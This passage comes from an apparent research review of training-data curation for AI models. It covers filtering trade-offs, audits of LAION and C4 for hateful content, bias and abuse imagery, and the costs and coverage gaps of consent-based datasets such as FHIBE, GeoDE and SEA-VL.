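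Chuang and colleagues did not train an English-only model on 29 billion pairs, so some of the improvement in English may come from longer training or larger batches rather than the pictures from other countries. Their results do show that a curator can avoid a loss in English by using more computation. Doing so barely helped with household objects, where accuracy on Dollar Street rose only from 37.2% to 37.9%. The researchers did not report those results by income, so readers cannot tell from the study whether poorer households benefited.

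### Small filtered datasets for language models

Research on text often favours strict filtering. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) filtered about 500 million German web documents for coherent writing, useful information and educational value. About 5% of the documents passed all three filters, and these contained 28 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers trained one model on 100 billion tokens by repeating this small dataset about 3.6 times, and another on a single pass through 100 billion tokens of randomly chosen text. The model trained on the small dataset averaged 39.2% on six tests, compared with 34.4% for the other. With models about three times larger, at 1 billion parameters, the advantage grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.1 points. It also persisted when the researchers doubled the amount of training and used each filtered document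 about seven times.

Starting with random text and finishing with filtered text gave 37.6%, less than using filtered text throughout. Broad training followed by a narrower dataset worked well in the image experiments, but those experiments tested different things, so the two results may not contradict each other. Pouget and colleagues measured both what the narrower data improved and what it harmed, while the German tests covered school science, general knowledge, common sense and following a story. The largest gain in the German tests was on easy science questions, from 41.1% to 50.6%, where a filter that favours clear, textbook-like writing would be expected to help.

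None of the six tests measured performance on dialects or compared demographic groups. Five were machine-translated from English, and the other was the German part of a multilingual general-knowledge test. A filter for textbook clarity would probably remove a conversation in Bavarian dialect, and these tests would not detect the loss. Aynetdinov and colleagues also did not check their models for demographic bias, and they warn that repeating the same text might amplify it.

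Filtering has improved benchmark scores in other languages too. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) reports better results on several benchmarks for Romanian, where good text is scarcer. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), French accuracy on tests translated from English was about 6% higher with the most strictly filtered data than with the least. These gains are in general ability and do not show whether speakers of regional varieties gained or lost.

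Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain why a filter can raise scores without preserving variety. A common type of filter learns to distinguish a small reference set of good documents from ordinary web text. If a kind of document has frequency *h* in the reference set and *w* on the web, an ideal filter gives it the score

score = *h* ÷ (*h* + *w*)

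Suppose news reports make up 2% of the reference set and 4% of the web, while explanations of physics make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. News reports score 0.33 and physics scores 0.91, even though news is twice as common in the reference set. The filter favours documents that are rare on the web as well as common in the reference set. By the same formula, text in a dialect missing from the reference set scores zero, however well written it is.

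In experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, stricter filtering usually improved test scores because the selected text resembled the tests more closely. They recommend using filters to remove bad text from a large collection rather than to reduce it to a tiny set of excellent documents, because small sets lack diversity. They did not test dialects or demographic groups.

Filtering doesn't always help, even on ordinary tests. A model trained on one of the other filtered German datasets that Aynetdinov and colleagues tried scored 33.1%, lower than one trained on random text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares an unfiltered web collection with filtered versions that keep between 2.1% and about 50% of it, and finds that training is "surprisingly resilient" to poor text. For models that combine images and text, *FineVision* (2025) reports that filtering by four quality ratings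 generally did not improve on the full dataset, though other ratings might work better.

*BERnaT* (2025) trained Basque language models on standard text, such as news and Wikipedia, and on a more diverse collection that included non-standard text. Adding the non-standard text improved results on dialects, social media and historical writing without lowering results on tasks in standard Basque. A curator who tested only on standard Basque would see no reason to keep the non-standard text.

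### Data, benchmarks and model size

Whether a curator notices some of these conflicts depends on the benchmark, and even a multilingual one can miss them. Crossmodal-3600 contains 100 pictures from each of 36 language regions. Pouget and colleagues tested models on it using English captions or English translations, and found no significant difference between those trained on English-only data and those trained on global data. They concluded that tourists had probably taken most of the pictures from non-Western countries. Twelve of the 100 pictures from the Arabic-speaking region showed cars.

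A better benchmark would reveal the conflict between English-only and global data but would not remove it. Global data also reduced accuracy on household objects in North America and Europe, so some people would notice the loss. The experiments with global data showed that the conflict depends on the size of the model and how much a curator can spend on training.

However, a larger model did not make up for missing data in *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026), which tests whether models pick out the same part of a picture when the prompt is in English and in another language. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.114 lower for languages with little training data than for those with plenty, and this gap grew to 0.143 in a larger model. The larger model did better on Arabic and Chinese but worse on Basque and Luxembourgish. The models also differ in design,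 so size may not be the only cause.

The preference for "male" comes mainly from the data, since it persisted at every dataset and model size and rebalancing the data can reduce it. The income gap is harder to attribute. The English filter causes part of it, but the Dollar Street test may also contribute because it uses ImageNet's category names, which may suit objects in richer homes better.

Māori is the clearest case of missing data, making up about 0.001% of the pages Wang and colleagues collected, or roughly a million examples in 100 billion. Raising its share to 1% meant repeating each example about 1,000 times, yet accuracy in finding the right picture for a Māori caption rose only from 0.4% to 3.8%. Further progress probably requires new material, which a curator would have to commission or obtain directly from Māori speakers.

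## Audits of web-scraped datasets

In an audit, researchers examine a dataset already in use. They count what it contains, or compare it before and after a cleaning step, to find out what scraping collected and what filters removed. Most of the datasets below come from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages.

### Hateful captions in LAION

LAION, a German non-profit, published two of the largest open image-text datasets. LAION-400M holds about 400 million pairs of image links and captions. LAION-2B-en, the English part of the later LAION-5B, holds 2.32 billion, according to *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023). Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, tested whether the larger dataset had a higher proportion of hateful captions.

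The researchers sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B-en. They used the program pysentimiento to score each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive language, and counted a caption if any score exceeded 0.5. The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, a relative increase of about 15%. The paper gives a more cautious figure of 12%, which compares the top of the margin of error for LAION-400M with the bottom of the margin for LAION-2B-en.

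These rates imply about 1.2 million such captions in LAION-400M and about 8 million in LAION-2B-en. At LAION-400M's rate, LAION-2B-en would still contain about 6.9 million, so its higher rate accounts for only about 1 million of the 8 million.

Size alone cannot raise a rate, so the way LAION enlarged its collection must have changed the mix of content. One possible cause is the CLIP filter, whose minimum score LAION lowered from 0.3 for LAION-400M to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. The research project Knowing Machines calculated that raising the minimum by just 0.01 would have removed about 937 million pairs from LAION-5B.

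Birhane and colleagues also suspect that LAION drew on worse parts of Common Crawl as it expanded. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by applying the old cut-off to the new dataset and measuring the rate again. If the difference disappeared, the looser filter would be the cause, and a curator could avoid the problem by accepting a smaller dataset.

The detector is another source of doubt. Birhane and colleagues knew of no research on how well it handles different varieties of English. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) repeats the measurement on every LAION-400M caption and finds that many of those scoring high for hatefulness contain sexual content. If LAION-2B-en has more pornography, that could raise its measured rate of hate.

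LAION also gave each image a safety score so that users could filter out explicit images. In the sample from LAION-2B-en, 6.25% of the images above the recommended cut-off had hateful captions, compared with 0.24% of those below it. Given these figures and the overall rate, dropping every image above the cut-off would leave about two-thirds of the hateful captions. Some of the worst captions accompanied inoffensive pictures, so a filter that examines only images would miss them.

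### Faces labelled "criminal"

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on the two datasets. They used 597 portraits from a research collection whose subjects had consented, been paid and stated their own race and gender. All the subjects wore the same grey T-shirt. Each model had to label each portrait as "human being", "animal", one of three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". All the labels except "human being" came from OpenAI's own test of CLIP.

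Three model designs were available in versions trained on each dataset. The table shows how often each version chose "criminal" for portraits of men.

| Model | Training dataset | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (ViT-B-16) | LAION-400M | 89% | 84% | 63% | 42% |
| Smaller (ViT-B-16) | LAION-2B-en | 49% | 38% | 27% | 10% |
| Smaller (ViT-B-32) | LAION-400M | 99% | 98% | 89% | 89% |
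| Smaller (ViT-B-32) | LAION-2B-en | 80% | 51% | 33% | 10% |
| Larger (ViT-L-14) | LAION-400M | 12% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| Larger (ViT-L-14) | LAION-2B-en | 77% | 71% | 61% | 29% |

With the larger dataset, the rate rose sharply in the largest model and fell in the two smaller ones. Gaps between groups followed a different pattern. In ViT-B-32, the rate fell for everyone, but the gap between Black and White men grew from 10 to 46 points. Curators could disagree about whether the extra data improved that model, depending on whether they want fewer insults or equal treatment.

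The choice of labels also matters. In the larger model, the rate of "criminal" for Black men rose by about as much as the rate of "suspicious person" fell, while "human being" barely changed, so the extra data had mostly replaced one insulting label with another. The rate of "human being" rose 50 points for Asian men and fell 56 points for White women.

Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels, wording or models could reverse the results. The model versions also differed in batch size and length of training, and only one of the three designs was large. The experiment shows that a bigger dataset does not reliably remove racist errors. It is weak evidence that size causes them, especially since gender associations stayed about as strong in random samples of up to 100 billion examples.

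Other evidence does link dataset size to bias. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied the snap judgements people make about character from faces. The more data a CLIP model had trained on, the more closely the structure of its biases resembled the structure of human biases.

### Abuse images and the cleaned re-release

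In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included many hundreds of images known to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Anyone who downloaded the images it linked to in order to train a model could have acquired illegal images without knowing it.

According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the researchers examined more than 32 million entries, concentrating on images that LAION's classifier had tagged as unsafe, so the search was not a random sample. They used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view the material themselves, and that a Canadian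 child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances and 1,008 confirmed ones.

LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) reported that the confirmed images made up 0.000017% of the dataset. This is a poor estimate of how common such images were, because it divides the number of confirmed images by all 5.8 billion entries, although the researchers had checked only about one in 180.

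LAION's own search covered far more. It had already computed a code for every image in the dataset, and it compared these codes and the images' web addresses against about 16 million supplied by child-protection organisations. It also used a list from Thiel. LAION removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. It calls this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound applies only to material that those organisations had already catalogued. Matching exact codes also misses resized or re-saved copies.

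To reduce the risk from uncatalogued images, LAION also removed about 65 million pairs that had both a very high "unsafe" score and suspicious words in the caption, or roughly 29,000 pairs for every known illegal link. A stricter version omits 176 million. The extra deletions make it harder for someone with an old copy to find the illegal links by comparing versions.

Even so, the first version lost only 1.1% of the dataset and the stricter one 3%, so scale was not a strong reason to tolerate the risk. Fair access suffered more, because the dataset was offline for eight months and users must now state their affiliation to get it. Checking the dataset against the lists before publication would have avoided the interruption. 404 Media found public chat messages from as early as 2021 in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of such images.

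### Pages that a word list removed

Filtering out harmful material can also remove text by or about some groups of people. This happened in C4, which excluded any page containing a word from a list of obscene words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the dataset without this filter to see what it had removed.

The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but these contained 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those kept. A longer document is more likely to contain a forbidden word, so the blocklist disproportionately removes long documents, whatever their subject.

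Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also read 50 discarded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these documents were offensive or sexual, so removing the list without replacing it would let much of this material back in.

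"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" (Dodge et al., 2021) examined the list of banned words used to filter C4, a web-scraped dataset. The paper compared dialects using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English.

Most of the scarcity of minority dialects in C4 has causes other than the word list. African American English makes up 0.07% of the remaining documents. If the list removed 42% of such documents, their share beforehand was still only about 0.11%. The rest of the scarcity must come from the selection of web pages in Common Crawl, C4's other filters or errors in the dialect model. Dropping the word list would keep many more of these documents, but they would still be a very small share of the dataset.

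### Pictures that CLIP removed

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited the type of filter that LAION used. They took 12.8 million image-caption pairs from CommonPool, the raw data for a data-filtering competition called DataComp, and kept the 30% whose captions best matched their images according to CLIP.

Language made the largest measured difference. English captions accounted for 35.5% of a sample, and 48% of them passed the filter, compared with 30% of all captions. This implies that only about 20% of captions in other languages passed, and that English grew to about 57% of the filtered data. Websites from non-Western countries also tended to have low pass rates, but when Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the differences between countries shrank and some non-Western regions did well. Part of the geographical bias is therefore a language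 bias, which fits the finding that translating captions before filtering improved results for Africa.

Captions with words for LGBTQ+ identities passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. The researchers also used Amazon's face-analysis software to estimate gender in about 11,000 images, each with a single face. Men outnumbered women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. The filter removed older women more often than older men, but younger men more often than younger women.

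A second method compared each face with portraits of people who had stated their own gender and race. This gave a smaller imbalance, with 26% more men than women before filtering and 39% more afterwards. The filter removed images classed as Asian most often, followed by White, Latino and Black, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of majorities gaining at minorities' expense.

All these rates depend on software that guesses the demographics of people in pictures. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) shows how much the results can vary with the software used. One program estimated that 57% to 61% of the people in LAION-5B were male, and another estimated over 70%. Both found a White majority, but one found more Middle Eastern people and fewer Asian people than the other. Such audits are more reliable for large majorities than for the small groups whose coverage is most in doubt.

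The CLIP filter did little to remove sexual material in particular. About 25% of the pairs from websites categorized as adult or extremist passed, not far below the 30% average. The filter selected pairs whose captions matched their images, and explicit images can have accurate captions.

### Websites that quality filters removed

For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the creators' interests, occupations and locations from their descriptions of themselves. They then applied ten filters from published language-model projects to another page from each site. Six are quality filters and four detect English.

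For most filters, the researchers simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. A filter modelled on GPT-3's, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users link to, removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. When set to keep only the top 10% of pages, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. A filter trained only on Wikipedia favoured the pages of sopranos, conductors and composers.

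Another filter, from DeepMind's Gopher model, uses fixed rules about length, repetition and common words. It removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors'. Shops' and designers' pages often rely on pictures and product lists and contain little ordinary prose.

Lucy and colleagues had predicted that filters would favour organisations, which can afford editors, but all of them favoured individuals overall. They also unexpectedly found no significant relationship between a country's wealth and its filter scores. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations did score slightly lower on the model-based quality filters.

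The English detectors had the clearest geographical bias. CLD2, for example, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Eastern Asia has many product-heavy websites, but Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Some detectors mistook foreign names for another language. Others rejected bilingual pages, including pages with a full English version.

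The table compares removal rates from the three audits.

| Filter | Removed more often | Removed less often |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | African American English, 42% | White-aligned English, 6% |
| C4's word list | Hispanic-aligned English, 32% | White-aligned English, 6% |
| CLIP score | Captions in other languages, about 80% | English captions, 52% |
| CLIP score | Women, 75% | Men, 72% |
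| CLIP score | Black women, 71% | Black men, 65% |
| Gopher's rules | Eastern Asian websites, 31% | Northern European websites, 26% |
| Gopher's rules | Organisations, 28% | Individuals, 26% |

When a filter discards most of a collection, even modest differences in removal rates can greatly change the mix that remains. The word list's removal rates for African American and White-aligned English are 36 points apart, while the CLIP filter's rates for English and other languages are only 28 points apart. Yet the CLIP filter distorts the mix more. An English caption was about 2.4 times as likely to survive the CLIP filter as one in another language, while a document in White-aligned English was 1.6 times as likely to survive the word list as one in African American English.

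### Languages covered in name only

A dataset can list a language without containing much usable text in it. According to Dodge and colleagues, 51 volunteers who spoke 70 languages examined five public multilingual collections, including the multilingual version of C4, for *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021). The volunteers judged whether the text was in the language on its label and how good it was. The parts for rare languages were often unusable.

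Even an accurate language detector can fill a rare language's section of a dataset with mostly mislabelled pages. Suppose a scrape of 1 million pages includes 100 in a rare language. The detector recognises 90 of them but also mislabels one in every 1,000 other pages as that language. The section then has 90 correct pages and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about 8% of its pages are in the right language. Scraping ten times as many pages gives 900 correct pages and about 10,000 wrong ones, so the percentage stays the same.

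A stricter detector might recognise only 50 of the pages but mislabel just one in 100,000 of the others. The section would be 83% genuine but would lose almost half of the pages in a language that had few to begin with. Asking speakers to check the looser selection would keep all 90 genuine pages, but they would have to read more than 1,000 pages.

The same arithmetic applies to the largest collections. The dataset of 100 billion image-text pairs had about a million examples labelled as Māori. A detector that mislabelled one page in 100,000 as Māori would produce a million false examples. The Māori examples may be correctly labelled, but their count alone doesn't prove coverage.

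Broad labels can hide gaps in common languages too. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51.3% of the pages in C4, an English dataset, were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Websites may be hosted outside their authors' countries, so these figures probably understate how many pages were written by people in India and Nigeria. India was the third most common location in the self-descriptions that Lucy and colleagues collected.

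### When owners refuse or withdraw

Website owners can tell crawlers not to copy their pages, and people can ask curators to remove material about them. Honoring these requests makes the process of building a dataset fairer. It skews the remaining data only if the excluded material differs from the rest.

Refusals by website owners probably remove a larger share of a filtered dataset than of the raw collection. Hong and colleagues found that the CLIP filter passed pictures from stock-photo websites far more often than those from any other category of site, and that many of the sites with the highest pass rates sell the pictures it selected. Their owners have a commercial reason to refuse. If, for example, such sites supply 2% of a raw collection and 60% of their pictures pass a filter that keeps 30% overall, they would make up 4% of the filtered dataset. Their refusal would therefore remove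 twice as large a share of the filtered dataset as of the raw collection.

Refusals would not always make a dataset less diverse. American and British news sites also had unusually high pass rates, so their withdrawal might reduce the proportion of Western material, although the curator would lose carefully edited text. A single refusal could do much more harm in a language with few websites. If one newspaper published 600 of the 1,000 available pages, its withdrawal would remove most of the coverage.

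A curator can measure the effect of refusals by calculating the share of each language, country and type of website that they remove, just as auditors do for filters. Ignoring refusals would restore the missing pages but would be unfair to their owners. Paying for a licence or commissioning new material is fairer, and a later section covers the costs of both.

Withdrawals by individuals are usually too few to affect a dataset's scale, but someone has to find the pictures first. Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them but removed every one it found in the dataset. The Register describes an artist who found medical photographs from her surgery in LAION-5B, though she had never agreed to their use there.

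Withdrawal also has limited effect once a dataset is public. LAION asked users to delete their old copies but could not force them to. Hong and colleagues point out that copies of withdrawn datasets have continued to circulate and appear in published research, and that changing a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Asking people before release therefore protects them better than offering to remove their data afterwards.

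### Tracing causes

Auditors who compare a dataset before and after filtering can establish that the filter changed the mix of groups, but not that it responded to the groups themselves. Hong and colleagues note that some groups' pictures may come from websites with better captions. A filter that scored only caption quality would then favour those groups too. To test this, researchers could change a single identity word in a caption, keep the picture the same and see whether the filter's score changed.

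The remedy depends on the reason. If a filter penalises the word "lesbian", the curator needs a different filter. If the captions on certain websites are poor, the curator could rewrite them and keep the pictures.

Tracing a model's behaviour to its data is even harder. Dodge and colleagues gave 294,000 questions about pairs of ethnicities to a model built on one trained on C4. The model tended to choose "Jewish" for favourable descriptions and "Arab" for unfavourable ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". But the researchers say they did not show a causal link. The model's later training on other data could also have contributed.

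In C4's articles from Al Jazeera, the two groups appeared alongside equally positive language. Researchers could therefore train one model on text with the usual gap and another on text without it, keeping the amount and subjects as similar as possible. If only the first model favoured one group, the text would be the likely cause.

Audits also cannot show whether open datasets are worse than private ones. The Stanford researchers scanned only LAION's dataset, so other public collections may contain abuse images too, as Fortune (2023) reported. Outsiders cannot scan a company's private training data. Judging curators by the number of faults auditors find would therefore favour those who do not publish their data.

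## Cost records of datasets built with consent or permission

Curators who ask people before using their data rarely publish their costs. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) give an unusually full account of the costs of the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a collection of photographs for testing whether computer vision models work equally well for different people. They compared FHIBE with 27 other datasets used for such tests and found cost information for only one of them.

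### FHIBE's accounts

Sony AI bought 28,703 images from three data vendors for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. It released 10,318 of them, showing 1,981 people. It spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. Each released image therefore cost about $30 to collect, or about $74 with the other spending included.

Neither figure includes staff costs. Twenty-five researchers, engineers and project managers worked on FHIBE at least part-time at some point in its two to three years. If they averaged one day a week for two and a half years, at $150,000 per full-time year, their time would have cost about $1.9 million, or another $182 per image. The hours and pay rate are invented, but the estimate suggests that staff time could easily have been the largest cost.

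The table shows what happened to the images Sony bought, valuing each at the average price.

| Outcome | Images | Share | Purchase cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality or outside the specifications | 6,868 | 24% | $74,000 |
| Problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 | 20% | $63,000 |
| Signs that the sender was not the person pictured | 3,848 | 13% | $41,000 |
| Other reasons | 1,814 | 6% | $20,000 |
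| Released | 10,318 | 36% | $111,000 |

Xiang and colleagues itemise only about 40 of the 1,814 images in the fourth row. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) mention in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that the team also dropped images at random from groups that had more than needed, which may account for many of the rest.

About a third of the purchase price went on images that were rejected because of paperwork problems or doubts about who had sent them. If those images had been usable, collection would have cost about $15 per released image instead of $30. Making sure that consent was genuine may therefore have doubled the cost of collection, excluding legal fees.

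A second project of this kind should be cheaper. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader said the team had not expected the dataset to be "that big of a deal", and hoped others could now copy the process and scale it up. If the next project collected ten times as many images and the $450,000 did not rise, the average cost per image would fall from $74 to about $34. The real saving would be smaller because staff looked at every image, and more images would need more checking.

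### Consent, withdrawal and pay

Everyone recognisable in a FHIBE picture had to sign a consent form, including friends or relatives who appeared beside the main participant. Sony designed the form to comply with the European Union's data protection law and used it in every country. Each picture's copyright owner signed a separate agreement. Vendors could not help participants sign up or pay them to recruit others, in case people felt pressured to agree.

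All the project's materials were in English, so participants also had to answer two out of three language questions correctly. This made it more likely that people understood what they were signing, but it excluded anyone who did not read English.

Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. According to Hutiri and Hoag, Sony confirms the person's identity, deletes the data within 30 days, uploads a new version of the dataset and asks every registered user by email to delete the old one. Withdrawal cannot undo research or software that others have already produced with the pictures.

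Sony has also promised to replace a withdrawn picture, where possible, with one that matches it on pronouns, age group and ancestry. This requires spare pictures with valid consent. If most of the spares are pictures the team dropped from overrepresented groups, few are likely to match when someone from an underrepresented group withdraws. Sony would then have to commission a new picture or accept a poorer match.

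Privacy protections limited what users can test with the dataset. The team collected information about disability and pregnancy but published only totals, so users cannot check whether a model works worse for disabled people. The team also left out children. Xiang told AIhub that including them would have made the dataset more useful and diverse, but would have raised complicated questions of privacy and rights. Staff used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates in about 10% of the pictures. This had less effect, as four kinds of model performed about as well on the altered pictures as on the originals.

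Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time a task took. The median payment to people who supplied pictures was 12 times that minimum. This could still be a small sum, since 71.5% of the images came from lower-middle-income countries. Where the minimum wage is 50 cents an hour, for example, it would be $6 an hour. Xiang and colleagues do not say how the $10.75 per image was divided among participants, annotators and vendors.

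### Pay as an incentive for fraud

Good pay also made it more tempting to submit other people's photographs. Vendors offered more for pictures of people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave senders a reason to lie about who they were. Minimum-wage rules may have encouraged some to claim they lived in richer countries.

An automated search found pictures that were already online, and the team removed all 321 images of the 70 people concerned. The search tool had a false-positive rate of 62%. Reviewers also looked for contradictions, such as a landmark that did not match the location the sender gave. In all, the team removed 3,848 suspicious images, linked to 1,718 people.

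The team then searched by hand for 400 of the 2,017 people who remained and found 14 of them (3.5%) online. At that rate, they would find about 57 more among the other 1,617. Some of these people may have posted their own pictures, so finding them online does not prove that they never consented, but it leaves some uncertainty about who had agreed, even after an expensive consent process.

The checks also made the dataset less balanced. The people in the excluded pictures were more likely to be older, to have lighter skin and to have European, American or Oceanian ancestry, and FHIBE was already short of older people. In-person photography would have made fraud harder, but the team wanted varied, natural pictures and allowed participants to submit existing ones.

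### Gaps that remained in FHIBE

Africa supplied 44.7% of FHIBE's images, Asia and Oceania 40.6%, North America 6.0%, Europe 4.4%, and Latin America and the Caribbean 4.2%. Africa's large share corrects a common bias, since African images make up 3% or less of three widely used scraped datasets. But low-income economies supplied only 0.3% of FHIBE's images, or about 31.

Europe's 4.4% is about 450 images, enough for a rough test of how well a model works there. The shortage is more serious when users combine attributes. Sony had aimed for about equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, or roughly 200 images in each, but ended up with too many younger people and people of African or Asian ancestry.

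Adding skin tone and dividing ancestry more finely produces 1,234 groups of 1 to 1,129 images each, with a median of nine. The main participants supplied about six images each, so a group of nine images might show only two people.

If coverage requires at least 30 images per group, more than half of these groups have too few. Raising just the smaller half to 30 would take about 13,000 more images, more than the whole dataset contains, and would cost about $390,000 at $30 each. One image can count towards several groups, which would reduce the number needed, but people in the smallest groups are likely to cost more to recruit.

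More spending could not have closed every gap in coverage. Sony excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and the states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. The datasheet gives no reason for the choice of states, but all four have laws that cover biometric data such as face measurements.

Consent also seems to have reduced visual variety. Xiang and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different images would be as varied as the dataset. FHIBE scored about 70, while three scraped datasets scored between 86 and 151. Two earlier datasets built with consent scored 29 and 42, so better collection can narrow the gap. People in FHIBE tend to stand near the middle of the picture and close to the camera, which is probably why many models did better on it than on scraped test sets. A good score on FHIBE may overstate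 how well a model handles pictures of people who are off-centre or farther away.

The money spent on FHIBE paid for detailed labels on each picture. For example, face-verification models, which judge whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she". The researchers used these labels to trace the difference to greater variation in hairstyles. In this case, better labels could reduce the need for more data, because a developer could work on making the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more pictures of women.

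### GeoDE's price and regional difficulties

GeoDE's pictures cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total. The price covered payments to photographers and checks of the pictures by the vendor, Appen. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose three or four main countries in each region, partly according to where Appen already had workers. In Africa these were Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. GeoDE is therefore balanced between regions but provides little information about most of the countries within them.

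Some objects were harder to find in some places. The table gives the smallest counts among the 240 combinations of object and region.

| Object | Region | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | Americas | 84 |
| Wheelbarrow | West Asia | 122 |
| Wheelbarrow | East Asia | 130 |
| Flag | East Asia | 139 |
| Stall | West Asia | 143 |

Every other combination of object and region has at least 150 images, and the largest, African backyards, has 670. All 240 combinations are well above a threshold of 30 images. Wording caused one of the early shortages. Contributors sent too few images of stoves until the researchers explained that any electric, gas or induction cooking surface would count.

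### What GeoDE adds to training

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether these pictures were worth their price as training data. They trained one model on 38,353 ImageNet pictures and another on 8,533 ImageNet pictures plus 29,820 from GeoDE, in each case training only the final layer of an existing model. Both sets were the same size, so any gain came from the choice of pictures.

Average accuracy on GeoDE's test pictures rose from 66.9% to 87.8%. Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 86.7% for Africa and from 69.9% to 90.0% for Europe, so the gap fell from 7.2 percentage points to 3.3.

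Part of this gain came from training and testing on pictures collected in the same way. Dollar Street is a fairer test because other photographers took its pictures. Average accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 60% to 69%. Accuracy on light fixtures rose from 36% to 63%, but it fell from 76% to 68% on dustbins and from 89% to 85% on stoves. The GeoDE training pictures cost about $32,000, or roughly $3,600 for each percentage point gained on Dollar Street.

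Another experiment shows how much the collection method matters. When tested on other Dollar Street pictures, a model trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures did as well as one trained on 3,000 from GeoDE. When tested on GeoDE pictures, a model trained on all 4,788 available Dollar Street pictures did worse than one trained on 250 from GeoDE. The researchers concluded that a GeoDE picture is worth more. But in both tests, matching the pictures from the test's own source required at least 12 times as many from the other source. This is far from the budget models' assumption that sources are interchangeable.

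Adding GeoDE pictures from a single region improved accuracy most in that region, but also improved it in Europe. Accuracy was still rising when the researchers ran out of pictures, so a larger collection would probably have raised it further.

### Crowdsourcing and crawling in SEA-VL

Cahyawijaya and colleagues report times rather than prices for SEA-VL, their dataset of Southeast Asian culture. Crowdsourcing brought in roughly 10,000 images in 85 days, or about 120 a day, and reviewers accepted 8,018 of them. Filtering produced about 1.27 million images in four days, or more than 300,000 a day, and the share that was culturally relevant was nearly as large as for the crowdsourced images. One passage of the paper gives only 495,000 filtered images, which would still be more than 120,000 a day.

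Filtering also saved the cost of asking people for permission. The crawled pictures came from LAION and COYO, another large web collection, so the people in them had not agreed to take part. Crowdsourcing contributors could submit only pictures they owned and had to blur faces and number plates.

Contributors earned points instead of money, and those with 200 points became co-authors. A picture from Indonesia, Singapore or the Philippines was worth two points, and one from Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar or Timor-Leste was worth four.

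Double credit did not correct the imbalance between countries. Indonesia had 3,242 accepted pictures, Laos 157, Brunei 72 and Timor-Leste 12. Population explains little of this. Singapore, with 6 million people, had 1,542 pictures, and Vietnam, with 100 million, had 541. Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited mainly through social media, mailing lists and their own contacts, and think that local representatives would have reached more places. Using representatives would require spending the money that a volunteer project saves.

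Authorship is worth more to people who want an academic career than to a farmer or a shopkeeper. Offering authorship as compensation may therefore influence who contributes, even when the points system favours neglected countries.

### Generated images as a substitute

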